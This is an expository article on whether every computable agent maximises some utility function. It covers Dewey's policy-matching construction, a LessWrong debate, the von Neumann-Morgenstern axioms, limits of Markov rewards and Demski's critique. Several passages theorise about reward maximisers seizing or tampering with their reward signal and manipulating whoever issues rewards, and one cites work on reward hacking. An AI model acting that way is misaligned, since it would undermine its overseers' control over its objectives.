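# Utility-function descriptions of agents and the idea of a machine that maximises any objective plugged into it

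## Agents, utility functions and the claim at issue

A utility function assigns a number to each item in some domain, such as the possible outcomes of a decision, with higher numbers for more preferred items. An observer can use one to describe what a person, an animal or a program already does, and an engineer can choose one as an objective and then build a machine to pursue it.

A short construction produces a utility function that fits any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce. Some writers have taken this as support for a plan to build one general intelligent machine and plug in any objective. Whether it supports the plan depends a good deal on what the terms mean, so the definitions come first.

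### Choosing once

An agent is anything that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them. People and chess programs are agents, and this definition is broad enough to include thermostats too.

Suppose an agent has to choose between £40 for certain and a coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, gives the usual way of setting this up. A gamble is a probability distribution over a set of outcomes, and a utility function $u$ gives each outcome a real number. On the standard theory, a rational agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

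$$EU(P)=\sum_x P(x)\,u(x)$$

If the agent's utility is the number of pounds, the sure £40 scores 40 and the toss scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so the agent tosses the coin. If its utility is instead the square root of the number of pounds, each extra pound counts for a little less than the one before. The £40 then scores about 6.3 and the toss scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent takes the £40. The two agents differ only in $u$, since they have the same beliefs about the coin and do the same calculation.

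An agent's beliefs can change while $u$ stays the same. If the cautious agent learns that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the toss scores 7 and the agent switches to it. But nothing it could learn about the coin would determine whether it should care about pounds or their square roots. According to an essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), an agent's utility function contains information that its beliefs do not. The essay connects this with the gap David Hume observed in 1739 between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be.

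The theory does not specify which utility function an agent should have. *Utilities and rationality*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Central Florida, defines a rational agent as one that chooses the actions that maximise its expected utility, given its knowledge. It leaves the function open, with examples that include scientific discovery, pleasure, public respect and number of followers.

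### Acting over time

A general intelligent machine would act repeatedly, seeing what happened after each action, rather than make a single bet. An observation is any information the agent receives along the way, and a history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

A thermostat's actions are "heat on" and "heat off", and its observations are "cold" and "warm". One possible history is off, cold, on, cold, on, warm. The thermostat's policy is to start with the heat off, turn it on after "cold" and turn it off after "warm". The policy also covers histories that will probably never happen, such as a year of unbroken "cold". An agent is computable if some program, given any history, would return the agent's next action.

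A utility function for an agent of this kind can take a whole history as its input, where the function in the coin example took a sum of money. The expected utility then belongs to a policy. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* is one place to see how this works. In *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009), the environment is an unknown function that returns an observation for each sequence of actions, and the agent gives some nonzero probability to every computable function of that type. Write $q$ for an environment, $\pi$ for a policy, and $h(\pi,q)$ for the history that results when the policy meets the environment. Then

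$$EU(\pi)=\sum_q P(q)\,U(h(\pi,q))$$

so long as the sum converges, which it does if the utilities are bounded. This is the coin-toss calculation again, with possible environments in place of heads and tails.

A maximiser works by comparing the expected utility of its options and taking the option with the highest. Calling a system a maximiser is therefore a claim about what goes on inside it, which is stronger than the claim that some utility function fits its behaviour. A utility function that fits an agent's behaviour is an as-if description, whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. A thermostat has as-if descriptions, though it contains only a switch that responds to temperature.

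The formula also makes it fairly clear, at least on paper, what "plugging in" an objective would mean. The designer replaces $U$ and keeps the probabilities $P$ and the search for the best policy. A plug-in machine is a single system that takes an objective as a separate input and acts competently for that objective. Designers would like to have one because they could then state a purpose without programming the behaviour that serves it. Someone who wanted a warehouse to run cheaply would define what counts as cheap and leave the machine to work out the shelving and the routes. They could use the same machine for a different purpose by giving it a different function.

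The field's vocabulary reflects this hope. Hibbard (2014), a book on the ethics of AI, discusses utility-maximising agents in a chapter titled "How Should We Instruct AI?" The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* uses the term "utility engineering" for designing utilities so that the resulting policies have desirable properties. It also warns that this is hard when nobody can directly measure what matters, as with teacher effectiveness. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a future AI whose goals come from a utility function over states of affairs. It contrasts this AI with present reinforcement learning agents, which aim only at expected reward and might seize control of the reward itself.

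*Universal agents and utility functions* gives a worked example of the substitution. It starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises an external reward signal, without tying that signal to any pattern in the world. The post replaces the signal with a utility function that the designer defines. This change takes only one line of notation, but according to the post, the really hard part is describing the patterns that people value, which is strictly harder than specifying rewards.

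### Tyler's claim and the reply

The question of whether the general description supports the plug-in machine comes from an argument on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. The thread, *Deadlines and AI theory*, began on a different topic. Its opening post points out that a real machine has to act in time. An invention with 1,000 design variables, each with 10 possible values, has 10<sup>1000</sup> candidate versions. No machine could score them all, so a real one would have to rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts for finding good candidates without checking every one.

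One participant illustrated this with a programming contest. Entrants had to write a program that divides a monochrome image into its two textures, and the organisers ranked the programs by accuracy over tens of thousands of images. Accuracy was the objective, but the participant's program never calculated it because it did not have the data. The participant got the method mostly from reading about human vision, not from scoring possible methods.

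Tim Tyler had written an article about the general description, which came up in this discussion. Another commenter, who had skimmed the article, reduced the utility function to a single line of code that returns 1 if the action is the one the agent would take and 0 otherwise. The commenter called this "True but generally meaningless."

Tyler disagreed. He wrote that the main point of having one framework for the utility functions of all agents is that people can then measure and compare them. He added that the framework also shows that the idea of making a programmable machine first and "plugging a utility function into it" afterwards is quite general.

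The critic answered no, because the utility function in question is a copy of the agent. It gives 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else, so whatever maximises it does what the agent does. The proof that every computable agent maximises some utility function relies on this function, which we can call the policy-matching utility function. The critic said that a person also has a utility function in this sense, which gives 1 for doing what the person wants to do, but that it may be no simpler than the person's brain. Someone could write an agent with the same function, and that agent would work by simulating the person.

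Tyler restated the claim in nearly the same words and disputed the part about brains. He wrote that a brain might contain useless noise, and that the human genome quite likely contains the essentials of the human utility function. The critic replied that DNA is a recipe, not a blueprint, and that it contains no human culture. Neither changed position on the main point. The critic wrote that, for an agent that does not already work by maximising something simple, the mathematically proven description includes a complete copy of the agent, and a maximiser equipped with it would only relay the agent's actions.

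In *Learning What to Value*, a Usenet discussion of Daniel Dewey's paper of that name, Tyler (2011) wrote that if the part that evaluates outcomes belongs to the agent, designers can "wire in" both the framework for maximising expected utility and the goal, but that if it belongs to the environment, the agent has to work out the goal from a reward signal. He seems to have had a fairly concrete machine in mind, so the distinction is not merely about definitions.

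Curt Welch, the other main participant, objected that no practical AI would run simulations of the future before every move. Tyler replied that this was "more or less" how he expected machine intelligences to work, but added details that he thought made it more practical. The machine would predict its own future sense data, which he considered rather different from predicting physics, and might do so at a high level of abstraction. It could also bundle actions into habits and evaluate its options only when it had something to decide.

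### Three statements

The LessWrong argument runs together three statements that need separate treatment:

1. Every computable agent has a utility function that describes its behaviour.
2. One machine could maximise any utility function given to it.
3. The truth of (1) is a reason to build the machine in (2).

Tyler's wording is milder than (3). "The idea is quite a general one" could mean only that, for any behaviour a computer could produce, there is some utility function that would lead a maximiser to behave that way, which adds little to (1). It becomes an argument for building the machine only if such generality is an advantage of the design. The critic evidently took it as an argument for building the machine, because the reply was about what anyone would gain by plugging the function in.

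Statements (1) and (2) also differ in what comes first. In (1), the agent comes first, so whoever writes a function to fit it can consult the agent. In (2), the machine exists before anyone has chosen an objective, and it has to work with any objective it is later given.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is easy to confuse with (2). The thesis is that the final goals of artificial agents are independent of their levels of intelligence. Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a narrower version, part of which is that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Such agents could exist even if each goal needed its own agent, built from scratch, whereas a plug-in machine would have to serve all the goals with the same machinery.

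An example with a strong chess player and two utility functions shows how (1) could be true while (3) fails. The first function gives 1 to any game in which the player's side delivers checkmate, and 0 to any other game. The second gives 1 to any game in which that side always makes the move the player would have made, and 0 to any other game.

A weak chess player can write the checkmate function in a few lines from the rules, so the skill has to come from the machine that maximises it. But evaluating the copying function requires a way of finding out what the player would do. All the skill is therefore already in the function, and the machine only has to read off the next move.

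Designers of a plug-in machine want to give it objectives like the checkmate function, which they can write without knowing how to achieve checkmate. But a function that merely copies the player is enough to make (1) true of the player, and the same holds for every other computable agent. So (1) could hold without exception and still give designers no reason to build anything. The failure of (3) would not count against (2), though, because a machine that takes objectives as input might be possible, and well worth building, for reasons unrelated to the general description.

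## The proof that every computable agent maximises some utility function

A chess player maximises the function that gives 1 to any game in which it makes its usual moves, and the same construction works for any agent with a definite policy. The AI researcher Daniel Dewey wrote down the general version in a 2011 draft of "Learning What to Value". Tyler, who had argued for the result for years, thought the proof was essentially the same as one he had given.

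### The construction

Take an agent $A$ that acts for $m$ steps. Write $a_k$ for the action at step $k$, $h_{<k}$ for the history before that step, and $A(h_{<k})$ for the action that $A$ takes after that history. The policy-matching utility function for $A$ is

$$U_A(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_k=A(h_{<k}) \text{ for every } k\le m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Dewey's claim is that a maximiser with this utility function behaves as $A$ does at every step.

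Suppose that all the maximiser's actions so far are ones $A$ would have taken. If it takes $A$'s action now and at every later step, the finished history is certain to score 1, the highest possible score. If it takes any other action now, the history contains a mismatch that nothing later can remove, so the score is certain to be 0. The maximiser therefore takes $A$'s action. The argument applies at step 1, because there are no earlier actions to mismatch, then at step 2, and so on to the end.

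The proof does not use the maximiser's beliefs. In the coin-toss example, changing the probability of heads changed the cautious agent's choice. Here every comparison is between a guaranteed 1 and a guaranteed 0, so the maximiser would copy $A$ just as faithfully if its beliefs about its surroundings were wildly wrong.

### What Dewey wanted it for

Dewey's draft was about how to design extremely intelligent machines that keep behaving as their designers intended. It was not an attempt to show that utility functions are a good way to describe agents. The draft started from AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises an external reward signal. In an appendix, "Ultraintelligent Reward Maximizers Behave Badly", Dewey argued against that starting point, because a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser has a motive to manipulate whoever or whatever issues its rewards.

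Dewey therefore wanted a wider class of agents that did not depend on a reward signal, and built on the treatment of expected utility in Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents*. Dewey's observation-utility maximiser applies its own utility function to whole histories, and evaluates possible futures by the function it has now. Rewriting that function would usually not help bring about futures that score well by the current one, so Dewey thought the agent would be quite unlikely to do it.

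Dewey had argued that reward maximisers share a characteristic pattern of behaviour. The draft then presents the proof as a concession that observation-utility maximisers have no such pattern, because "the set of O-maximizers coincides with the set of all agents". Tyler saw the same fact as a point in favour of the framework, and recommended the paper to people who doubted that utility functions could describe humans.

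Some readers doubted that the new class was wider than the class of reward maximisers. Bill Hibbard proposed turning any observation-utility maximiser into a reward maximiser by setting every reward to zero until the last step and setting the last one to the expected utility. Dewey replied that rewards, by definition, reach the agent from the environment as part of its observations, so an agent that calculates its own rewards from a formula is not a reward maximiser. In the Usenet discussion that Tyler began in April 2011, Curt Welch objected that any real machine must contain hardware that calculates the value of its options. An intelligent enough machine could tamper with that hardware, whether the designer counted it as part of the agent or the environment.

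Dewey seems right about the definitions, though the reply doesn't resolve Welch's worry about real hardware. Neither point affects the proof, which concerns only which policy scores best. Reward functions are just as flexible if they can be chosen to fit the agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a step-by-step version of Dewey's idea to prove that any policy is optimal for some reward function. Actions the policy might take earn 0, and all others earn −1.

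Dewey's paper appeared that August in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. The six-page published version keeps observation-utility maximisers, now under that full name, but omits the proof that every agent is one. Dewey had four pages to cut, so length may be the only reason for the omission.

The emphasis also changed slightly. In the draft's abstract, Dewey planned to examine several designs based on AIXI and compare what each would need to behave well. In the published abstract, he moves more directly from the trouble with reinforcement learning to a proposed remedy, the value learner. This agent starts without knowing its utility function and learns it from experience, provided its designers specify what counts as evidence about it.

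### A thermostat with two steps

The thermostat from the previous section has only two actions and two observations, so it can be checked completely. In a run of two actions, it starts with the heat off, then turns the heat on after "cold" or leaves it off after "warm".

A history consists of an action, an observation, a second action and a second observation, which makes 16 possible histories. The last observation cannot affect the score because it arrives after the thermostat has finished acting, so each row of this table covers two histories.

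| First action | First observation | Second action | What the thermostat would have done | $U_A$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | cold | on | off, then on | 1 |
| off | cold | off | off, then on | 0 |
| off | warm | on | off, then off | 0 |
| off | warm | off | off, then off | 1 |
| on | cold | on | off at the first step | 0 |
| on | cold | off | off at the first step | 0 |
| on | warm | on | off at the first step | 0 |
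| on | warm | off | off at the first step | 0 |

Four of the 16 histories score 1. To find the best policy, a maximiser also needs probabilities. Suppose that with the heat off, the first observation is "cold" 70% of the time and "warm" 30%. Because every history scores 1 or 0, a policy's expected utility is the probability that it produces a history scoring 1.

Hay treats an agent as a function from its past observations to its next action. Under this definition, there are eight policies to compare, each with a first action, a response to "cold" and a response to "warm".

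| First action | After "cold" | After "warm" | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | on | off | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 |
| off | on | on | 0.7 |
| off | off | off | 0.3 |
| off | off | on | 0 |
| on | either | either | 0 (four policies) |

Only the thermostat's own policy scores 1. Changing the 70% to any other figure strictly between 0 and 100% changes the scores of the next-best policies, but the thermostat's policy still scores highest. If "warm" could never happen, though, a policy that differed only in its response to "warm" would tie with the thermostat's, because the two would never act differently.

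There is a similar gap for histories that the thermostat's own actions rule out. In the previous section, a policy had to cover every possible history, including those that begin with the heat on. Of the 32 such policies, four score 1 because they act as the thermostat does in every history it could encounter.

This matters if, for example, a fault turns the heat on at the first step. The history will then score 0 whatever happens next, so a maximiser of $U_A$ has no reason to return to the thermostat's policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* scores each step separately, deducting one point for the fault and another for any further mismatch, so the maximiser does return to the policy. Dewey's function is enough to prove the theorem, but the step-by-step version reproduces the agent's behaviour more robustly.

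### What the proof needs

The utility function must be able to depend on the agent's own actions, as a function of whole histories can. Suppose it could depend only on the observations, and the heater were disconnected. The room would warm and cool in the same way whatever the thermostat did, so all eight policies would have the same expected utility, and no choice of function could single out the thermostat's. Outcome utilities, which depend only on how things turn out and are covered in the next section, can fail in the same way.

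The definition of $U_A$ works for any agent that has a definite action for each history, although the result is usually stated only for computable agents. Writing $U_A$ as a program does require a computable agent, because the obvious program runs $A$ on each stage of the history and compares its answers with the actions taken. AIXI, for example, has a definition, but *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that it is not computable. A policy-matching function for AIXI therefore exists mathematically (given some rule for breaking ties), but nobody could program it by calling AIXI as a subroutine.

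The fixed number of steps also helps here. If the agent acted for ever, a program checking its history could find a mismatch but never confirm that there were none.

The proof also needs a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action after the same history. Suppose that after "warm" the thermostat turns the heat off with probability 0.9 and on with probability 0.1. Then "the action $A$ would have taken" no longer refers to a single action, so $U_A$ is undefined.

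One repair is to fix the source of the randomness. Most programs that make random choices generate a long stream of random-looking digits from a starting number, called the seed. With the seed fixed, the program always makes the same choices after the same history, so Dewey's construction applies again. The resulting maximiser reproduces the choices the program makes with that seed, but not the nine-in-ten tendency itself.

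The alternative is to accept ties and count any action the agent might take as a match, as the scoring rule in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* does. The random thermostat's policy is then optimal, but so is a policy that always turns the heat off after "warm", or one that always turns it on, because the function records which actions are possible but not how often the agent takes each one.

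No cleverer function over histories would recover the frequencies. Suppose that after "warm", turning the heat off leads to an expected utility of $u_{\text{off}}$ and turning it on leads to $u_{\text{on}}$. An agent that turns it off with probability $p$ gets

$$p\,u_{\text{off}}+(1-p)\,u_{\text{on}}$$

which can never exceed the larger of the two. If they differ, the agent does best by always taking the better action. If they are equal, every value of $p$ does equally well. So a nine-in-ten policy can tie for best but can never be the only best policy. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) derives the general fact from the same property, that expected utility is linear in the policy's probabilities. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* likewise observes, for agents that respond to their whole history, that a deterministic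 policy is always among the best.

### When every policy is optimal

If the thermostat instead chooses at random at every step, with some chance of either action, then every action scores 0 because the thermostat might take it. The utility function built to describe the thermostat is therefore constant.

A constant utility function gives the same number to every history, so all policies have the same expected utility and all are optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this is a problem for anyone trying to infer a person's objective from their behaviour, because a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever the person does.

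It also gives a much shorter proof that every agent maximises some utility function. If every history scores 7, nothing the agent could do would score higher than what it does. This proof needs no construction and covers even random and uncomputable agents. But the same function fits every agent equally well, so it carries no information about any of them. A system built to maximise it would have no reason to choose one action over another, so its behaviour would depend entirely on how it broke ties.

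Dewey's function does better than this, because it gives a lower score to any behaviour that could depart from $A$'s. This is the useful sense of "maximises some utility function", and the proof establishes it for deterministic agents.

### How far the result goes

The theorem is that, for every deterministic agent, there is a utility function that only that agent's behaviour maximises.

Nothing in the proof places $U_A$ inside $A$, and the thermostat still contains only a switch. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* treats this as the normal situation. There, a utility function is external to the agent and defines the problem that the designer has to solve, and an agent may contain an explicit representation of it but does not have to. (Whether the function does any work in a maximiser that has to run $A$ to evaluate it is a separate dispute, which comes up later.)

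The proof gives no reason to expect the function to be short either. The obvious program for $U_A$ includes a copy of $A$, as the LessWrong critic pointed out. Any program for $U_A$ can also be turned into a program that behaves like $A$, by trying the possible actions after each observation and keeping the one that still allows a score of 1. So the shortest program for $U_A$ cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that behaves like $A$. A different utility function might also fit $A$ and be far simpler, as the checkmate function is for a perfect chess player, but Dewey's argument does not help to find it.

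The utility function is not unique. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* sets out to characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Even the original two-step thermostat maximises many utility functions. One of them gives 5 to histories that begin off, cold, on, 2 to those that begin off, warm, off, and 0 to the rest. The thermostat's policy then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1, and the next best policy gets 3.5. The thermostat's policy is therefore the only optimal one for this function, as it is for $U_A$. But if the thermostat responds in its usual way, this function ranks a cold room above a warm one, while $U_A$ ranks the two equally.

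## What the utility function ranges over, and when having one rules anything out

An agent choosing between two options at a time might take A over B, B over C, and C over A. No numbers for A, B and C fit these choices. The first two choices require $u(A)>u(B)$ and $u(B)>u(C)$, so $u(A)>u(C)$, but the third requires $u(C)>u(A)$. Giving all three options the same number avoids the contradiction only by making every choice a tie.

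Numbers do fit the agent's choices if we assign them to pairs of a menu (the set of options on offer) and a choice from it. We assign 1 to taking A from the menu of A and B, 1 to taking B from B and C, 1 to taking C from C and A, and 0 to the other three pairs. The agent then always picks the option with the higher number. This is a small example of the policy-matching utility function, since we filled in the six numbers by looking up what the agent does.

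Numbers for options rule out some patterns of choice, but numbers for pairs rule out none. Three options give three menus of two, which allow 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 patterns of choice. Numbers for the options alone, without ties, amount to a ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, each with its own pattern, so the two remaining patterns, which are cycles, are ruled out. With ten options there are 45 menus of two and about 35 trillion patterns, of which 3,628,800, or roughly one in ten million, fit a ranking. Someone who discovers that an agent's choices among ten options fit a ranking has therefore learned a great deal about the agent, but would learn nothing from discovering that they fit numbers for pairs.

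A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to. The wider the domain, the less we rule out by saying that some utility function fits an agent. So "this agent has a utility function" has no definite content until we specify the domain, and the domains people use differ a lot.

### Outcomes and lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked with preferences between lotteries, their name for gambles like the coin toss. Write $L\succeq M$ when the agent likes lottery $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $pL+(1-p)N$ for a compound lottery that gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. The theorem, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents as one answer to why anyone should expect agents to maximise utility, has four axioms:

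1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L\succeq M$ or $M\succeq L$, or both.
2. Transitivity: if $L\succeq M$ and $M\succeq N$, then $L\succeq N$.
3. Continuity: if $L\succeq M\succeq N$, then for some probability $p$ the agent is indifferent between $M$ and $pL+(1-p)N$.
4. Independence: $L\succeq M$ exactly when $pL+(1-p)N\succeq pM+(1-p)N$, for every $N$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.

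Independence is the least obvious of these. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and can flip one of two coins, which have the same chance of landing heads. Both coins give chocolate on tails, but on heads the first gives an apple and the second gives a banana. Independence requires the person to prefer the first coin, whatever the chance of heads.

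The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

$$L\succeq M\iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x)\ \ge\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so $au+b$ works as well as $u$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a utility of 4.3 means nothing by itself. Two utility functions mean the same thing when they rank the same options in the same order.

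Here, saying that an agent has a utility function is a substantial claim, because an agent can violate any of the axioms. The cyclic chooser violates transitivity. The best-known violation of independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who asked people to consider two choices.

| Choice | Option | Chance of £5 million | Chance of £1 million | Chance of nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
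| First | Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First | Risky | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | Safer | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| Second | Riskier | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the shot at £5 million in the second. Write $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ for the utilities of nothing, £1 million and £5 million. The first choice requires

$$u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.89\,u_1+0.01\,u_0,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.11\,u_1>0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0$$

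and the second requires

$$0.10\,u_5+0.90\,u_0>0.11\,u_1+0.89\,u_0,\quad\text{so}\quad 0.10\,u_5+0.01\,u_0>0.11\,u_1$$

These contradict each other whatever the three numbers are, so caution about money cannot explain the pattern. The square-root agent from the coin-toss example is cautious, but it takes the riskier option both times, with expected utilities of about 1,114 against 1,000 in the first choice and 224 against 110 in the second.

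What went wrong is easier to see if we split off the 89% chance of an outcome that both options share. That outcome is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. In both choices, the remaining 11% offers either a certain £1 million or a ten-in-eleven chance of £5 million. Independence therefore requires the person to choose the same way both times.

Allais offered this as an argument about "the rational man", as Mongin (2019) emphasises in *The Allais paradox*, not as a finding about how people behave. A later section discusses whether agents ought to satisfy the axioms. The relevant point here is that a utility function over sums of money rules the pattern out.

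Allais's choices can maximise expected utility if the utility function has a slightly wider domain. Ending up with nothing may be worse for someone who has turned down a certain £1 million, so it can count as a separate outcome with its own utility. Suppose ordinary nothing has utility 0, £1 million has 1, £5 million has 1.2, and nothing after refusing a certain £1 million has −2. In the first choice, the risky option has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.02 = 0.99, so the person takes the certain £1 million, which has utility 1. In the second choice, no certain £1 million is on offer, and the riskier option has the higher expected utility, 0.12 against 0.11. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, treat redescribing outcomes as a general strategy for defending the axioms, and examine how well it handles Allais's choices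 and two other famous counterexamples.

### Rewards for states and actions

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the usual domain is narrow in a different way. The reward function gives a number for each state and action, and the objective is the sum of these numbers over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. Such a reward is "Markov", meaning that it depends only on the current state and action.

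Even this domain is wide enough for a designer to single out any one deterministic policy that responds only to the current state, by deducting a point for every action the policy would not take, as in the last section. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the question of expressing a task "rather trivial" if the task is just one such policy. Difficulties arise when several policies are acceptable.

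Suppose a robot may start in any square of a three-by-three grid, and its task is to always go in the same direction. (If it runs into a wall, it stays where it is and keeps pushing.) Four policies do this: always north, always east, always south and always west. A Markov reward function that makes all four optimal has to make every direction a best action in every square. Nine squares with four directions each give 4<sup>9</sup> = 262,144 deterministic policies, and all of them are then optimal, including those that change direction from square to square, so no Markov reward function makes only those four optimal.

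In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that the problem arises for three kinds of task that a designer might try to convey to a learning agent through rewards alone: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of the sequences of states and actions that policies produce. For each kind, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward expresses. A small example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and any reward that makes both optimal also makes it optimal to use the same action in both states.

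For a finite environment, Alice can use an algorithm from Abel and colleagues that either produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. They ran it on batches of 200 random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of several environments without any single reward function expressing it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will be in may therefore have no correct reward function to write down.

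Skalse and Abate use a stricter test, which requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because learning programs seldom find the best one. By this standard, a single reward can combine several objectives only as a fixed weighted sum. It cannot express the aim of maximising whichever objective is doing worst, because the right action then depends on which objective has fallen behind so far.

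The square-root agent also fails the stricter test. Given a reward that counts pounds, no other Markov reward always adds up to the square root of that reward's total, at least when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, as it nearly always is in practice. How much an extra pound adds to the square root depends on how many pounds the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that number. An instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" is difficult for another reason: it concerns what the agent could do rather than what it does. A designer with a complete map can translate it into rewards for one environment, but those rewards will not work in every other environment.

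The other small example is to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No Markov reward makes this the only optimal policy, because whenever the equal mixture is optimal, so is "always rock". For the same reason, no history utility could recover the random thermostat's nine-in-ten tendency, so taking the whole history into account does not help here. It does help with the robot, because a history utility can give 1 to histories with a constant direction and 0 to the rest.

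Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a Markov reward exists. They represent a goal as a preference relation on lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function $u$ on histories, and a reward that may depend on the whole history follows at once: at each step, pay the agent the change in $u$ that the step brings about. For a Markov reward they need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Together the five axioms hold if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for each single step $t$ such that

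$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the front. (A step here is an observation together with an action.) Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the agent's preference between them, or erase it, but can never reverse it.

A robot without sensors shows why "always go in the same direction" fails this condition. Its history contains only its moves, so NE means a step north followed by a step east. The goal requires NN to rank above NE, which by the equation means $u(N)>u(E)$. It also requires EE to rank above EN, which means the opposite, $u(E)>u(N)$. Bowling and colleagues trace Abel's two-state example to the same axiom.

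Adding memory fixes both cases. If the state includes the robot's last direction, a reward of 0 for repeating it and −1 for changing it expresses the goal. This moves some of the history into the state, so it again widens the domain to accommodate a goal that had been ruled out. Other goals, such as providing the fastest service while keeping expected energy use below a limit, can violate independence or continuity. When that happens, no utility function on histories represents the goal, however much the agent remembers.

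*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, whether or not they suit it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the desire to keep a promise as an example of a goal that Markov rewards cannot easily express unless the designer chooses carefully what goes into the state. Designers accept these limits because utility functions with narrow domains are easier to work with. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a learner would see almost none of them twice, whereas standard planning methods handle Markov rewards well.

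### Computable functions of complete worlds

A utility function could also range over complete physical configurations of the universe. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski calls this view "reductive utility" and argues against it. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about these configurations, its preferences are a function that assigns each one a number, and a program can calculate that function to any desired accuracy. The last condition seems natural, since an agent that uses a utility function presumably has to evaluate it.

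Demski's counterexample is an agent that gets 10 for pressing a button, on any day, and −10 if it never does. Each world can be written as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on all the others. No program can calculate this utility, even to within 1. Given the string of all zeros, such a program would have to stop at some point, after reading, say, a million digits, and print a number near −10. It would print the same number for a string whose only 1 is in the two-millionth place, because the first million digits are the same, but the utility of that string is 10. The same argument shows that a computable utility function can never depend much on digits far enough along the string.

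The goal seems simple enough for an agent to have, so Demski would rather drop the assumption that utility is assigned to complete worlds than rule the goal out. His alternative starts from the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who assign utility to events, such as "I press the button this week", without assuming that complete worlds exist. It is mainly required that the utility of an event be the average of the utilities of the separate ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. An agent of this kind doesn't have to evaluate an infinite string. It needs only a probability $p$ that it will ever press the button, which makes its expected utility $20p-10$. Suppose it starts with $p=0.9$, for an expected utility of 8, and gives half of that 0.9 to the first day, half of the remainder to the second, and so on. After five days without a press, $p$ has fallen to about 0.22 and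 the expected utility to about −5.6.

Demski's second complaint is about describing worlds in physical terms. If worlds consist of particles and the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function must contain a detector that finds those things among the particles. An agent that discovers better physics would also have to redefine the function's domain.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepted this second problem in a review of Demski's post but did not think it was a reason to reject utility functions. Kosoy's own formalism, infra-Bayesian physicalism, keeps the utility function and handles the problem by changing how the agent takes expectations. Roughly, the agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and prepares for the worst of them. Kosoy concedes that the formalism has drawbacks, mainly a condition called the monotonicity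 principle.

Kosoy doubted that anyone needs goals like the button, and showed that defining utility over events does not always make them computable. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after $n$ steps. A computer can calculate the probability of anything that might happen over a finite number of days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate. In the discussion that followed, Demski explained that he wanted to cover as many coherent preferences as possible to avoid excluding some that humans have.

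Lopez-Wild gives a computable version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. It assumes that an agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms and are continuous, and that for any simple gamble an algorithm can list the gambles the agent ranks strictly above it and those it ranks strictly below it. Under these assumptions, there is a computable utility function, and a program that can consult the preferences can calculate it. The theorem doesn't cover Demski's button preferences because they are not continuous.

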